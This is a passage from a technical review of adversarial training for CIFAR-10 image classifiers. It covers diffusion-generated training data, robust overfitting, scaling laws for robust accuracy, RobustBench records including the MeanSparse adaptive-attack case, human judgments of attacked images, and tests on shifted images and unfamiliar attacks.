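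The last row shows that the record required neither a longer run nor a larger network than the earlier record. The gain was also larger with longer training, perhaps because a network that trains for longer on flawed images learns more of their flaws.

Each of these pairs differs in more than the generator. Pang and colleagues used squared error, whereas Wang and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and Rebuffi and colleagues used CutMix. A classifier labelled all the DDPM images.

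The 2023 paper includes a better comparison. Wang and colleagues also tried an older unconditional diffusion model, published by Yang Song and colleagues in 2021, first with its original sampler and then with EDM's. Every row below is for a WRN-28-10 and a million selected images.

| Generator | FID | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 model, original sampler | 10.06 | 86.97 | 60.53 |
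| 2021 model, EDM sampler | 2.98 | 88.09 | 61.46 |
| Unconditional EDM | 1.96 | 89.76 | 62.45 |
| Class-conditional EDM | 1.82 | 91.12 | 63.35 |

With EDM's sampler, the 2021 model produces images close in quality to those of DDPM, which has an FID of about 3.2. Training on its images gave 61.46% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 61.51% Pang and colleagues got with DDPM images. Replacing this model with the class-conditional EDM added 1.9 points at this training budget. About one point came from the better image quality of the unconditional model, and nearly as much came from class conditioning, which changes how the images get their labels.

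### How much image quality matters

Wang and colleagues varied image quality within one generator by changing the number of sampling steps. They trained a WRN-28-10 on a million images from each setting.

| Steps | FID, class-conditional | AutoAttack (%) | FID, unconditional | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78 | 37.78 | 57.19 |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81 | 2.64 | 61.92 |
| 15 | 1.85 | 63.24 | 2.00 | 62.31 |
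| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35 | 1.96 | 62.45 |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03 | 2.01 | 62.24 |

"Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training" concludes that a low FID leads to high clean and robust accuracy. The relationship is clear when the images are very poor. Going from five to ten steps lowers FID from 35.54 to 2.48 and raises robust accuracy by 5.0 points. Improving FID further to 1.82 adds only 0.5 points, and the differences between 15 and 40 steps are about as large as the variation between runs. Even the five-step images raise accuracy by 3.4 points over training without generated images.

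The five-step scores are slightly suspect because the class-conditional network has lower accuracy under 40 steps of PGD (57.33%) than under AutoAttack, which is normally the stronger test. Any error would have to be large to change the overall pattern.

FID also ranks some generators wrongly. Class-conditional images from ten steps have a worse FID than unconditional images from 20 steps (2.48 compared with 1.96), but they led to a more robust network (62.81% compared with 62.45%). FID ignores labels, so it misses part of what makes a training set useful. Wang and colleagues computed it against the training images, so copying those images would not worsen a generator's score either.

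Similar improvements in FID also came with different gains in robust accuracy on different datasets. FID fell from 5.58 with DDPM to 2.09 with EDM on CIFAR-100, and from 4.89 to 1.39 on SVHN. With one million images and 400 epochs, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 4.3 points higher for the WRN-28-10 and 5.0 points higher for the WRN-70-16 than for the squared-error networks of Pang and colleagues. On SVHN, the gain was only 0.8 points.

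Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, doubt that image quality is the most essential factor. They cite evidence that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones. They also found that a WRN-28-10 needed 14 principal components of its features (the directions of greatest variation) to keep 99% of its clean accuracy after ordinary adversarial training, but 11 when the training included generated images. They infer that generated images lead the network to concentrate useful information in fewer directions. They present their doubt as a direction for further research and did not compare generators of different quality. Their doubt is compatible with the sampling experiment, where quality stopped mattering much once the images were fairly good.

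### More images and the end of robust overfitting

Wang and colleagues then varied the number of generated images while keeping the WRN-28-10, the batch size of 512 and the 400 epochs. The last column follows from the training setup, because each run uses about 14 million generated images, counting repeats.

| Generated images | Best epoch | AutoAttack, best epoch (%) | AutoAttack, last epoch (%) | Average uses of each generated image |
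|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37 | 45.29 | – |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71 | 48.85 | 280 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85 | 53.42 | 140 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91 | 59.11 | 70 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76 | 62.77 | 28 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35 | 63.50 | 14 |
| 5 million | 395 | 64.05 | 64.05 | 2.8 |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53 | 64.51 | 0.3 |

Robust overfitting lowered robust accuracy by 9.1 points when training used no generated images, and it disappeared with 500,000 generated images. The best epoch then came at the end of the run, so early stopping no longer made a difference.

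The figures suggest that accuracy declines because the network sees the same images too many times. Without generated images, accuracy peaked after 86 to 91 epochs, whether the run lasted 400 or 800 epochs and whether the batches held 512 or 2,048 images. With 50,000 generated images, it peaked when each had appeared about 120 times, and with 100,000, about 96 times. With a million, no run of this length repeats each image nearly that often. This fits the view that networks overfit by memorizing individual images, though it does not show why they do so. It also means that one-hot labels alone do not necessarily cause a decline.

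As the number of generated images increased, accuracy on the training set fell and accuracy on the test set rose. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that some generated images are difficult to classify robustly. A simpler explanation is that a larger training set is harder to memorize, even if its images are no more difficult.

They also report that additional images bring no significant improvement after 500,000, and attribute this to the network's limited capacity, though accuracy rose by another 1.8 points between 500,000 and 50 million images. Training length also limits the benefit, because after 400 epochs the network has not yet seen most of a set of 50 million images. But even at 1,600 epochs with batches of 2,048, increasing the set from 20 million to 50 million images from the same generator raised accuracy only from 67.14% to 67.17%.

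### Settings that change when data are plentiful

Several findings from the earlier studies of training settings depended on the shortage of data. The clearest case is the length of training. With 20 million generated images and batches of 2,048, the WRN-28-10 kept improving:

| Epochs | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack (%) | 63.69 | 65.66 | 66.31 | 67.14 | 67.22 | 67.31 |

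Part of this gain only makes up for the small number of weight updates in 400 epochs, which at this batch size is about 10,000, a quarter of the number with batches of 512. Training beyond 1,600 epochs adds almost nothing.

The finding on batch size also seems to reverse. *Bag of Tricks* found that 128 worked best for CIFAR-10, but with five million generated images and a fixed learning rate, Wang and colleagues got 63.90% with batches of 128, 65.21% with 512 and 65.50% with 2,048.

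This result is less certain because it conflicts with other figures in the same paper. With five million images and batches of 512, the score is 65.21% in the batch-size test but 64.05% in the image-count test, although the settings are supposed to be the same. With 20 million images and 400 epochs, batches of 2,048 scored 63.69% and batches of 512 scored 64.27%. The networks in the batch-size test may have trained for longer than 400 epochs. Large batches clearly work well in long runs, but the evidence that they are better in short ones is mixed.

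With a million generated images, data augmentation beyond the usual random crops and flips no longer helped. Crops and flips gave 63.35%, CutMix gave 62.81%, and four other methods gave between 62.86% and 63.30%. One of the four, IDBH, was designed for adversarial training and had been the best of the group without additional data. DeepMind's researchers had seen the same lack of benefit from CutMix on a network of this size.

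The weight β in TRADES also became less important for robustness. Raising it from 3 to 8 lowered clean accuracy from 91.83% to 90.25%, while robust accuracy stayed between 63.0% and 63.4%. The best value was 5, and higher values lowered clean accuracy without the gain in robustness seen in the original TRADES experiments.

The learning rate schedule also changed, though Wang and colleagues did not test it. The cosine schedule had done poorly in DeepMind's 2020 experiments, but the 2023 networks all use it and do very well. Lowering the learning rate slowly is probably harmful mainly when the network overfits.

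Label smoothing of 0.1 raised robust accuracy from 62.83% to 63.35%, about the same gain that *Bag of Tricks* had reported without generated images. Values of 0.3 and above were worse.

The best mixture of real and generated images changed only slightly. With five million images, using 20% real images beat using 30% at all three training lengths Wang and colleagues tried, but by at most 0.2 points.

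### What the records cost

Wang and colleagues emphasize that their method adds no training time per epoch, which is true because an epoch is defined as 50,000 images. Total training time still depends on the number of epochs, and the best networks need many.

On eight A100 graphics cards, one epoch of the WRN-70-16 took 9.93 minutes, so the 2,000 epochs used for each record took nearly 14 days. The best WRN-28-10 needed almost six days on four cards. Generating five million images with EDM, at 20 steps each, took 10.9 hours on four cards. At that speed, 50 million would take four and a half days, or, counting all the cards, about a sixth of the computing time needed to train the record network. EDM generated images about eleven times as fast as DDPM had for the Princeton team, which also used four cards.

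Wang and colleagues call adversarial training inefficient because it needs millions of generated images even for a dataset as small as CIFAR-10, and they leave this problem to future research. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) later concluded in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the record network was too large for the computing power used to train it, so some of that power was poorly allocated.

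## Later records, scaling laws and the limits of data

The 2023 record on CIFAR-10 stood for about six months. Since then the best score under AutoAttack has risen by another three points, mostly because developers trained on more generated images with more computing power. In the most informative work of this period, researchers tried to predict how high that approach could raise the score.

### Records since 2023

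The first improvement came from a different network design. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, compared design choices on ImageNet because earlier studies had mostly used CIFAR-10 and their results conflicted. They made the network deeper and narrower, shrank the image more gradually in the first layers, added small blocks that rescale each feature channel, and replaced ReLU with SiLU. Together, these changes raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy under PGD-10 at ε = 4/255 from 30.59% to 39.65%, with almost the same number of weights.

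On CIFAR-10 the gain shrank as the network and the training set grew. With a million EDM images, the new design raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.5 points for a WRN-28-10 and 1.3 points for a WRN-70-16. With 50 million images, it raised the WRN-70-16's accuracy from 70.69% to 71.07%. That set a record, but a gap of 0.4 points between two single runs is weak evidence that the design helped. The 3.5-point gain is also overstated, because Peng and colleagues measured their WRN-28-10 baseline at 61.66%, while Wang and colleagues had reached 63.35% with the same number of images, batch size and epochs.

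Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory then reached 73.71% with a WRN-94-16, and 71.59% with a much smaller WRN-82-8. The table lists the top five CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench as of April 2026, at the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Accuracies are percentages, and the last column gives the lowest accuracy under any known attack.

| Network | Year | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
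|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | 2024 | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| WRN-82-8 | 2024 | 93.11 | 71.59 | 71.59 |
| WRN-70-16, new design | 2023 | 93.27 | 71.07 | 71.07 |
| WRN-70-16 | 2023 | 93.25 | 70.69 | 70.69 |

MeanSparse, an operation added to a network after training, seemed to raise the record to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to it lowered the score to 73.10%, below the same network's score without MeanSparse. The same thing happened when its developers added it to the redesigned WRN-70-16, and on CIFAR-100.

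None of the CIFAR-10 entries is more recent than 2024. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench still ranked the 2023 network by Wang and colleagues first, at 42.67%. RobustBench is incomplete, though. It omits a vision transformer that Huang and colleagues trained in 2026, which reached 72.03% on CIFAR-10 and would rank third.

### A law for size, quantity and quality

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training. Language model developers use these laws to decide how to divide a computing budget between a larger network and more data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted one to adversarial training runs and added a term for the quality of generated images.

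They applied the training recipe of Wang and colleagues, almost unchanged, to eight Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights. The training sets held 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from EDM with five numbers of sampling steps and from two newer generators, with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. Apart from a few repeats, each network saw every image only once, so that the fitted scaling law would show the value of one more new image. The project took more than 230 training runs.

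With N for the number of weights and D for the number of training images, their main formula and its fitted constants are

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}.$$

L is the TRADES loss on the test images with β = 5. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third depends only on image quality, so it remains no matter how large the network is or how many images there are. Worse images raise the third term and lower the second, so adding more of them reduces the loss less.

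The formula predicted the losses well for two generators that the researchers had left out of the fit. To turn a loss into an accuracy, they fitted a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L.$$

This is accuracy under 40 steps of PGD on a margin loss, which is usually about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.

### How much computing power earlier work wasted

Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of three forward passes through the network. An adversarial step with TRADES takes 27, nine times as many, and the ten-step attack accounts for 21 of them. For these Wide ResNets, training required about 7,822 × N × D FLOPs in total.

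The best split of a fixed compute budget between the network and the training set is the one that minimizes the predicted loss. When the images are good, the two should grow at nearly the same rate, as in language models. A larger share should go to the network when the images are poor, because adding more of them helps less.

By this standard, the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues was too large and was trained on too few images. It had 267 million weights and was trained on 100 million images, counting repeats. Under the scaling law, the best use of the same training computation was a network with about 79 million weights, trained on roughly 340 million images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained such a network, the WRN-82-8 in the table. It scored 0.9 points higher and needed less than a third of the computation to classify an image.

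With better allocation, training could match the 2023 score using only 20% less computing power, so poor allocation does not explain why robust accuracy stayed near 70%. The 0.9-point gain may not come entirely from better allocation either. With the published constants, which are rounded, the formula predicts a gain of only about 0.4 points, and the new network also trained on images from better generators.

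The recommendation was also riskier than it looks, because the WRN-82-8 falls in a range that the researchers had excluded from the fit. They had left out networks with fewer than 100 million weights trained on more than 10 million good images, since small networks did worse than the formula predicted. The WRN-82-8's success suggests that the exclusion did little harm, and including those runs barely changed the constants.

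The 73.71% record required more computing power as well as better allocation of it. The WRN-94-16 model that set it has 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million images, 300 million of them unique. By the compute formula, training it took about seven times as much computing power as the 2023 record, which it beat by 3.0 points.

Like Wang and colleagues, they mixed real training images into the batches for most of these networks. One network trained only on generated images reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.27% on clean images. With a good generator, the classifier hardly needs real images, though the generator learned from them.

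### Extrapolating from the record

The formula can be checked against the record network and then pushed further. For N = 366 million, D = 500 million and an FID of 1.65, the best in the study, the three terms are

$$L = 0.059 + 0.075 + 0.561 = 0.695,$$

and the straight line converts this into an accuracy of 73.6%. Subtracting a point for AutoAttack gives 72.6%, about one point below the real score. The real images in the batches may account for the difference.

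If a developer makes both the network and the training set ten times as large, training takes a hundred times as much compute. The first term falls by a factor of 10^0.24, or 1.74, and the second by a factor of 10^0.23, or 1.70. The floor does not change, so the loss is 0.034 + 0.044 + 0.561 = 0.639 and the predicted accuracy is 77.8%. The table continues the calculation.

| Network and training set | FID | Predicted accuracy under PGD-40 (%) |
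|---|---|---|
| Record network | 1.65 | 73.6 |
| 100 times the computing power | 1.65 | 77.8 |
| 10,000 times the computing power | 1.65 | 80.3 |
| Unlimited | 1.65 | 83.7 |
| Record network, perfect images | 0 | 78.0 |
| Unlimited, perfect images | 0 | 89.8 |

According to the formula, perfect images (fifth row) would help the record network about as much as a hundred times the computing power. Training on them would be like training on 500 million real CIFAR-10 photographs.

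The last row shows the plateau near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues report. They estimate that even with perfect images, getting close to this plateau would take about 10^30 FLOPs, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs available at the time.

The plateau is much less certain than the nearer predictions. No generator in the study had an FID below 1.65, and the straight line used to convert loss to accuracy was fitted to networks that scored in the low seventies at best. The formula also assumes that the loss has a floor. The researchers tried two other ways of fitting the data. One has a more complicated term for image quality, and its floor of 0.52 corresponds to an accuracy ceiling of about 87%. The other is a simple power law without a floor. At 10^25 FLOPs, about 7,000 times the compute used for the record, and with images from one of the newer generators, the law without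 a floor predicts a loss of 0.50, while the other two predict 0.61 and 0.63. These losses correspond to accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%. The researchers describe the results of the three approaches as similar, which is fair for the advice on network size but not for the predicted accuracy at very large compute budgets.

### Attacked images that people also misread

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer matched their labels. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 test images that the record network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team classified every attacked image and marked their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, also classified the attacked versions.

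The three people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average. If they had also classified all the other 7,371 test images correctly, an assumption nobody tested, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 classified 44% of the attacked images correctly, which gives 85.31% on the whole set under the same assumption.

The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four human judges labeled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, the network and most of the judges gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had added recognizable features of another class. For example, one picture labeled "horse" looks like a dog after the attack. The other invalid images were too unclear to recognize.

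Perturbations within the 8/255 limit can change the true label of some CIFAR-10 images, contrary to the usual argument for that limit. The images are only 32 pixels wide, and an attack on a robust network tends to change the shapes that people also rely on. Milder attacks used in training can have the same effect. In one example, a horse looked like something between a horse and a dog after ten steps of PGD. This gives some direct support to Dong and colleagues' view that one-hot labels are unsuitable for some attacked training images.

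The human ceiling is only a rough estimate. The three judges worked on the project and had no special training for the task. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on attacked images than on clean ones, which implies that each person mislabeled roughly 300 to 400 clean images, compared with about 950 attacked ones. A third or more of their errors on attacked images may therefore be due to small, blurry photographs rather than the attack. The network also misclassified 632 test images without any attack.

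The close match between the human figure of 90.46% and the predicted plateau of 89.8% is probably partly luck, given how much the plateau depends on the formula. The two numbers also measure different things, because the people saw images designed to fool one particular network rather than images designed to fool them.

### Whether 100% is the right target

A perfect robustness score on CIFAR-10 is possible in principle, although Bartoldson and colleagues conclude otherwise. Yang and colleagues had shown that images of different classes in the dataset are far enough apart for some classifier to give the original label to every permitted change of every image. But some permitted changes make a picture of a horse look like a dog to people, and a network with a perfect score would still have to call it a horse. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim, that above some level a higher score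 would mean less agreement with human judgment.

One remedy is to remove the 727 invalid images from the test. The record network then scores 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. But these images are invalid only in the versions that AutoAttack found. Another change within the limit might fool the network and still leave the object recognizable, in which case the error should count. A different network would also produce a different set of invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues would prefer an attack that can produce only valid images, but they do not provide one.

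### More from the same 50,000 images

The scaling law describes one training recipe, so a better recipe could beat its predictions without more data. Huang and colleagues tried to make more use of the diffusion model itself. To remove noise from a picture, a diffusion model has to represent what the picture shows, and these internal representations may contain information that a classifier misses.

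Their method takes a training image, adds a little noise and records the activations in the middle of the frozen diffusion model. A small extra network maps the classifier's feature for the attacked image into the same space, and a new term in the loss rewards similarity:

$$L_{\mathrm{total}} = L_{\mathrm{AT}} - \lambda \cos\big(g(z(x')),\, h(x)\big).$$

L_AT is the usual adversarial loss, z(x′) is the classifier's feature for the attacked image, g is the extra network and h(x) is the diffusion model's representation. The weight λ is 1.2. After training, the developer discards g and the diffusion model, so classifying an image takes no more computation than before.

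On CIFAR-10 they used the same EDM model that had generated the training images. The table gives accuracies in percent without and with the new term.

| Network | Generated images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | None | 84.62 → 89.18 | 55.27 → 57.71 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12 → 92.32 | 63.35 → 64.09 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44 → 93.17 | 67.31 → 67.86 |
| Vision transformer | 50 million | 94.35 → 95.13 | 71.31 → 72.03 |

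The gain was largest without generated images, which suggests that the representations and the images partly provide the same benefit. Even after the longest training of the WRN-28-10, a gain of about half a point remained, and clean accuracy improved in every case. With a million images, training for 400 epochs with the new term worked slightly better than training for 800 without it.

The diffusion model learned from only the 50,000 training images, so earlier classifiers had not used all the information in those images. The diffusion model's training task also matters. When Huang and colleagues took the representations from a similar network trained to classify noisy images rather than remove the noise, accuracy fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, below the result without the extra term.

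Diffusion representations do not replace adversarial training. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) trained only a small classifier on top of a frozen diffusion model and reported up to 56% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The same classifier scored 39% under PGD-20, which should be the weaker attack, so the 56% figure is not credible. The method adds random noise to each input, which can disrupt an attack without making the classifier robust. Huang and colleagues found that robust accuracy dropped substantially when the attack averaged over the noise.

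### Quantity and curation in larger models

CIFAR-10 cannot show what happens with billions of real photographs. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 existing image models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They tested the models on images of ImageNet classes with altered colors, overlaid geometric patterns, added objects, corruptions and artistic renderings. These changes are often plainly visible, have no ε limit and do not use the model's gradients. The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model misclassifies after a change.

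Taken alone, ten times as much training data went with a success rate 3.2 points lower. But larger models usually have larger training sets. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, they got

$$\text{success rate} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{weights}).$$

Increasing the number of images from 1.2 million to 22 billion would lower the success rate by only 2 points, while using a model with ten times as many weights would lower it by 12.5 points.

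Data quality seemed to matter more than quantity. The most robust model was the largest version of DINOv2, which learned from 142 million carefully selected images without labels. Attacks on it succeeded 10.3% of the time, whereas the formula predicts about 20% for a model of its size and training set. Models trained on roughly 155 times as many images came close but did not beat it, and many of the CLIP models, trained on images and captions from the web, did worse than their large training sets would suggest. Because the comparison used finished models that differ in design and training method as well as data, it can't show that curation caused the difference.

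It also provides little evidence about the ℓ∞ benchmark, where attackers use gradients and make small changes. The human results differ too. Six people stayed above 93% accuracy even under the strongest geometric pattern, while the best of the five models tested misclassified about 13% of the images. The remaining errors under such attacks therefore come from the models and can't plausibly be attributed to wrong labels.

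### Dividing the remaining gap

The scaling law can be used to roughly compare the explanations for the gap between the record and 100%. The first three rows of the table are parts of the record network's predicted loss multiplied by the slope of the accuracy line. The last row is the difference between the predicted plateau of 89.8% and 100%.

| Part of the gap | Points of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Limited network size | 4.4 |
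| Limited number of generated images | 5.6 |
| Imperfect image quality | 6.1 |
| Remainder with unlimited size and perfect images | 10.2 |

The first two rows depend mainly on computing power, since a developer with a generator can make as many images as the budget allows. Together they account for 10 points, but a hundredfold increase in spending would recover about four of them.

The third row is closer to a true shortage of data. A better generator might make up part of the shortage from the same 50,000 photographs, as EDM did after DDPM. Sample-complexity theory implies a limit to this, because generated images add no observations. Training the generator on more real photographs would probably help further, as it did on TinyImageNet. The direct test would be to train the 2024 networks on hundreds of millions of real photographs that match CIFAR-10, which nobody has done.

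Wrong labels do not explain most of the current gap, though they could account for much of the last row. Of the record network's 2,629 errors, 1,902 were on images that the judges could still recognize. Even if no reasonable classifier could get the invalid images right, a better network could recover about 19 of the 26 missing points. The last row also includes any errors caused by the training recipe, which the researchers kept almost constant. The gains from diffusion representations show that the recipe can still improve, although on CIFAR-10 those gains were at most 1.3 points once generated images were plentiful.

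## What a robust accuracy score leaves out

Each CIFAR-10 record is the share of 10,000 test images that a network still classifies correctly when AutoAttack can change every color value by up to 8/255. This score is an upper bound on robustness to one kind of attack. It is more useful if the bound is tight and if the same networks stay ahead under other conditions.

### Admission rules and later attacks

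RobustBench accepts only networks that AutoAttack can test reliably. Most of AutoAttack's components follow gradients, so they would fail on a network that rounds its inputs to a few levels, because its gradients are zero. A network with random components can classify the same image differently each time, which makes its gradients noisy and its robust accuracy hard to define. If a network runs an optimization for every input, computing gradients through it takes a great deal of computation. Croce and colleagues argue that such defenses mostly hinder attacks without adding much robustness. They accept that the rules could discourage some research, and they plan to relax them if a reliable standard test appears.

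AutoAttack issues a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. A separate column gives the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest score from any attack so far and determines the ranking.

MeanSparse, whose apparent CIFAR-10 record did not survive an adapted attack, shows why the column is needed. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, added an operation before every activation function of an already robust network. For a feature value a in a channel with mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training set, the operation returns

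$$\begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the image, but an attacker can exploit them. Inside the band, however, the output is constant, so the gradient is zero. Amini and colleagues added the operation after training because zero gradients would have obstructed training, but zero gradients also obstruct an attacker in the same way.

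The adapted attack used the operation normally to classify images but replaced it with a smooth substitute to compute gradients. This lowered the CIFAR-10 score by 2.2 points, more than MeanSparse had seemed to add. RobustBench does not mark the entry as potentially unreliable, so the Square Attack warning evidently failed to detect the problem. Amini and colleagues had also chosen the band's width by searching for the highest measured robustness, which favors widths that happen to hinder the attack used to measure it.

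Another entry's score fell further. It added a block that solves a differential equation to a network by Rebuffi and colleagues, and its robust accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack. This dropped to 64.20% against adversarial examples made using the original network, which scored 66.56%.

Scores for ordinary adversarially trained networks have been much more stable. According to RobustBench, a 2024 attack called MALT lowered the leading CIFAR-100 score, held by Wang and colleagues, from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image.

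In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues compared AutoAttack with a large pool of attacks that look for the smallest change causing an error. On their scale, 100% means matching the best attack in the pool on every image. AutoAttack scored at least 98.6% on all 20 of their CIFAR-10 networks for ℓ∞ changes. An attack outside the pool could still do better, but AutoAttack's upper bound on robust accuracy seems fairly tight for this kind of network.

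### The case for a fixed test

Earlier attempts to compare defenses had serious flaws. Croce and colleagues describe one benchmark that averaged results over several attacks, even though an attacker needs only one to succeed. Another relied on outside researchers to submit attacks, and too few did. Researchers often tested new attacks on the same two networks, so some attacks may have been overfitted to them.

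RobustBench's maintainers run the same test, AutoAttack, on every network they receive and offer many of the networks for download. The test is very repeatable. When they ran it with four random seeds on four networks, the standard deviation never exceeded 0.02 points. A fixed test also exposed weak defenses that their developers had thought were effective, including the Tsinghua group's MMC loss.

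AutoAttack clearly separates adversarially trained models from ordinarily trained ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared many image models and found an average robustness score of 0.04 under AutoAttack, while the adversarially trained models scored about 0.6 to 0.7. Under a milder attack protocol, the models ranked in a substantially different order, with a rank correlation of 0.64 between the two protocols.

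A fixed test can lead developers to adapt their networks to it, perhaps unintentionally, as MeanSparse shows. The maintainers therefore encourage adaptive attacks on listed networks. They also warn that a high score does not guarantee safety in real use, where attackers are not limited to small changes.

### Sampling error and repeated use

A score also depends on which images happen to be in the test set. For a network whose true robust accuracy is p, the standard error on n randomly chosen images is

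$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0046,$$

or 0.46 points for a score near 70%. A 95% confidence interval extends about 0.9 points in each direction. RobustBench uses only 5,000 images for ImageNet, so the standard error there is about 0.7 points for a score of 60%.

If two networks near 70% had separate test sets, the standard error of the difference would be 0.65 points. But they face the same images and tend to fail on many of the same ones, so this figure is too large. A paired test, such as McNemar's, ignores the images that both get right or both get wrong. Suppose only the first network classifies b images correctly under attack, and only the second classifies c. The difference in accuracy and its approximate standard error are

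$$\frac{b-c}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

The redesigned WRN-70-16 by Peng and colleagues scored 71.07%, against 70.69% for the WRN-70-16 by Wang and colleagues, a gap of 38 images. If there were 400 images that only one network classified correctly, split 219 to 181, the standard error would be 0.20 points and the gap 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. With 1,000 such images, the gap would be 1.2 standard errors. The leaderboard lists only totals, so this test would require attacking both networks again and recording the result for each image.

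Further down the table, many networks have such similar scores that their ranks mean little. Five networks, including the one with hypersphere embedding, occupy ranks 62 to 66 with scores between 53.34% and 53.74%.

Even a significant paired test would show only that one trained network is better than another, so a claim about methods also needs repeated training runs. Wang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.12 points over five runs. With that much variation, the best of ten equally good runs would score about 0.2 points above the average by luck. Choosing the best epoch on test images also inflates the score, by about 0.2 points in experiments by Rice and colleagues.

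Researchers have been using the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for years, and they may have kept some methods because those methods suit these particular images. The leading networks largely keep their advantage on new images, which suggests that a good fit to the test images doesn't explain most of the progress. Croce and colleagues found a clear correlation between robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on other image sets with the same classes, including CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set. Repeated use may still have raised all the scores a little, which a correlation would not show.

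### Shifted images and unfamiliar attacks

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test of this kind in *OODRobustBench*, using 187 robust networks from RobustBench and other published work and 519 they trained themselves. For CIFAR-10, they attacked the networks not only on the original images but also on four alternative image sets and on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise. They also tested the original images with six attacks the networks had not trained against. One used a larger ℓ∞ limit of 12/255, and another used an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The other four recolored the image, warped it, or limited changes by a learned measure of visual similarity.

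The table shows robust accuracy in percent for some of the CIFAR-10 networks. The researchers used an attack that is faster than AutoAttack and gives similar results. The final rank combines the results on the shifted images and the unfamiliar attacks. HAT is a 2021 method designed to reduce the loss of clean accuracy.

| Network | Usual test | Shifted images | Unfamiliar attacks | Usual rank | Final rank |
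|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | 70.7 | 44.4 | 35.8 | 1 | 2 |
| Gowal and colleagues, DDPM images | 66.2 | 42.7 | 33.6 | 6 | 8 |
| HAT, WRN-28-10 | 60.9 | 35.1 | 30.2 | 22 | 57 |
| Hypersphere embedding, WRN-34-20 | 53.8 | 32.4 | 46.2 | 70 | 3 |
| Early-stopped PGD-AT | 53.5 | 32.0 | 27.8 | 72 | 89 |
| TRADES | 52.6 | 31.6 | 26.5 | 76 | 99 |

Models mostly keep their ranking when tested on shifted images. For most shifts, a linear fit to their usual scores explains more than 90% of the variation in their scores on the shifted images. HAT is an exception, losing 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9.

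The usual robust accuracy score explains more than 70% of the variation under attacks with a larger perturbation limit or a different norm, but almost none under warping and one of the visual-similarity attacks.

The most robust networks lose the most points under shift, and Li and colleagues conclude that progress on the usual test brings diminishing returns elsewhere. But the losses are nearly proportional to the usual score. The leading network averages 40.1% over the two kinds of shift, or 57% of its usual score, while a much weaker ResNet-18, at 43.3% on the usual test, keeps 58%. Li and colleagues also extend the straight lines to a perfect usual score and predict at most 66% on shifted images and 52% under unfamiliar attacks. These predictions are speculative, since no network in the study scored above 71% on the usual test.

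The hypersphere embedding network's jump from 70th to third needs more scrutiny. Li and colleagues consider the method promising against unfamiliar attacks, but its logits are cosines, and attacks that depend on logit scale had already overestimated its robustness. Croce and colleagues measured a 70% calibration error for a network by Pang and colleagues, probably this one. With about 85% clean accuracy, that implies an average confidence near 15%, as expected if the released network returns cosines without rescaling them. The four attacks outside the ℓp family may therefore have been too weak. Repeating them with larger logits would show whether the advantage is real.

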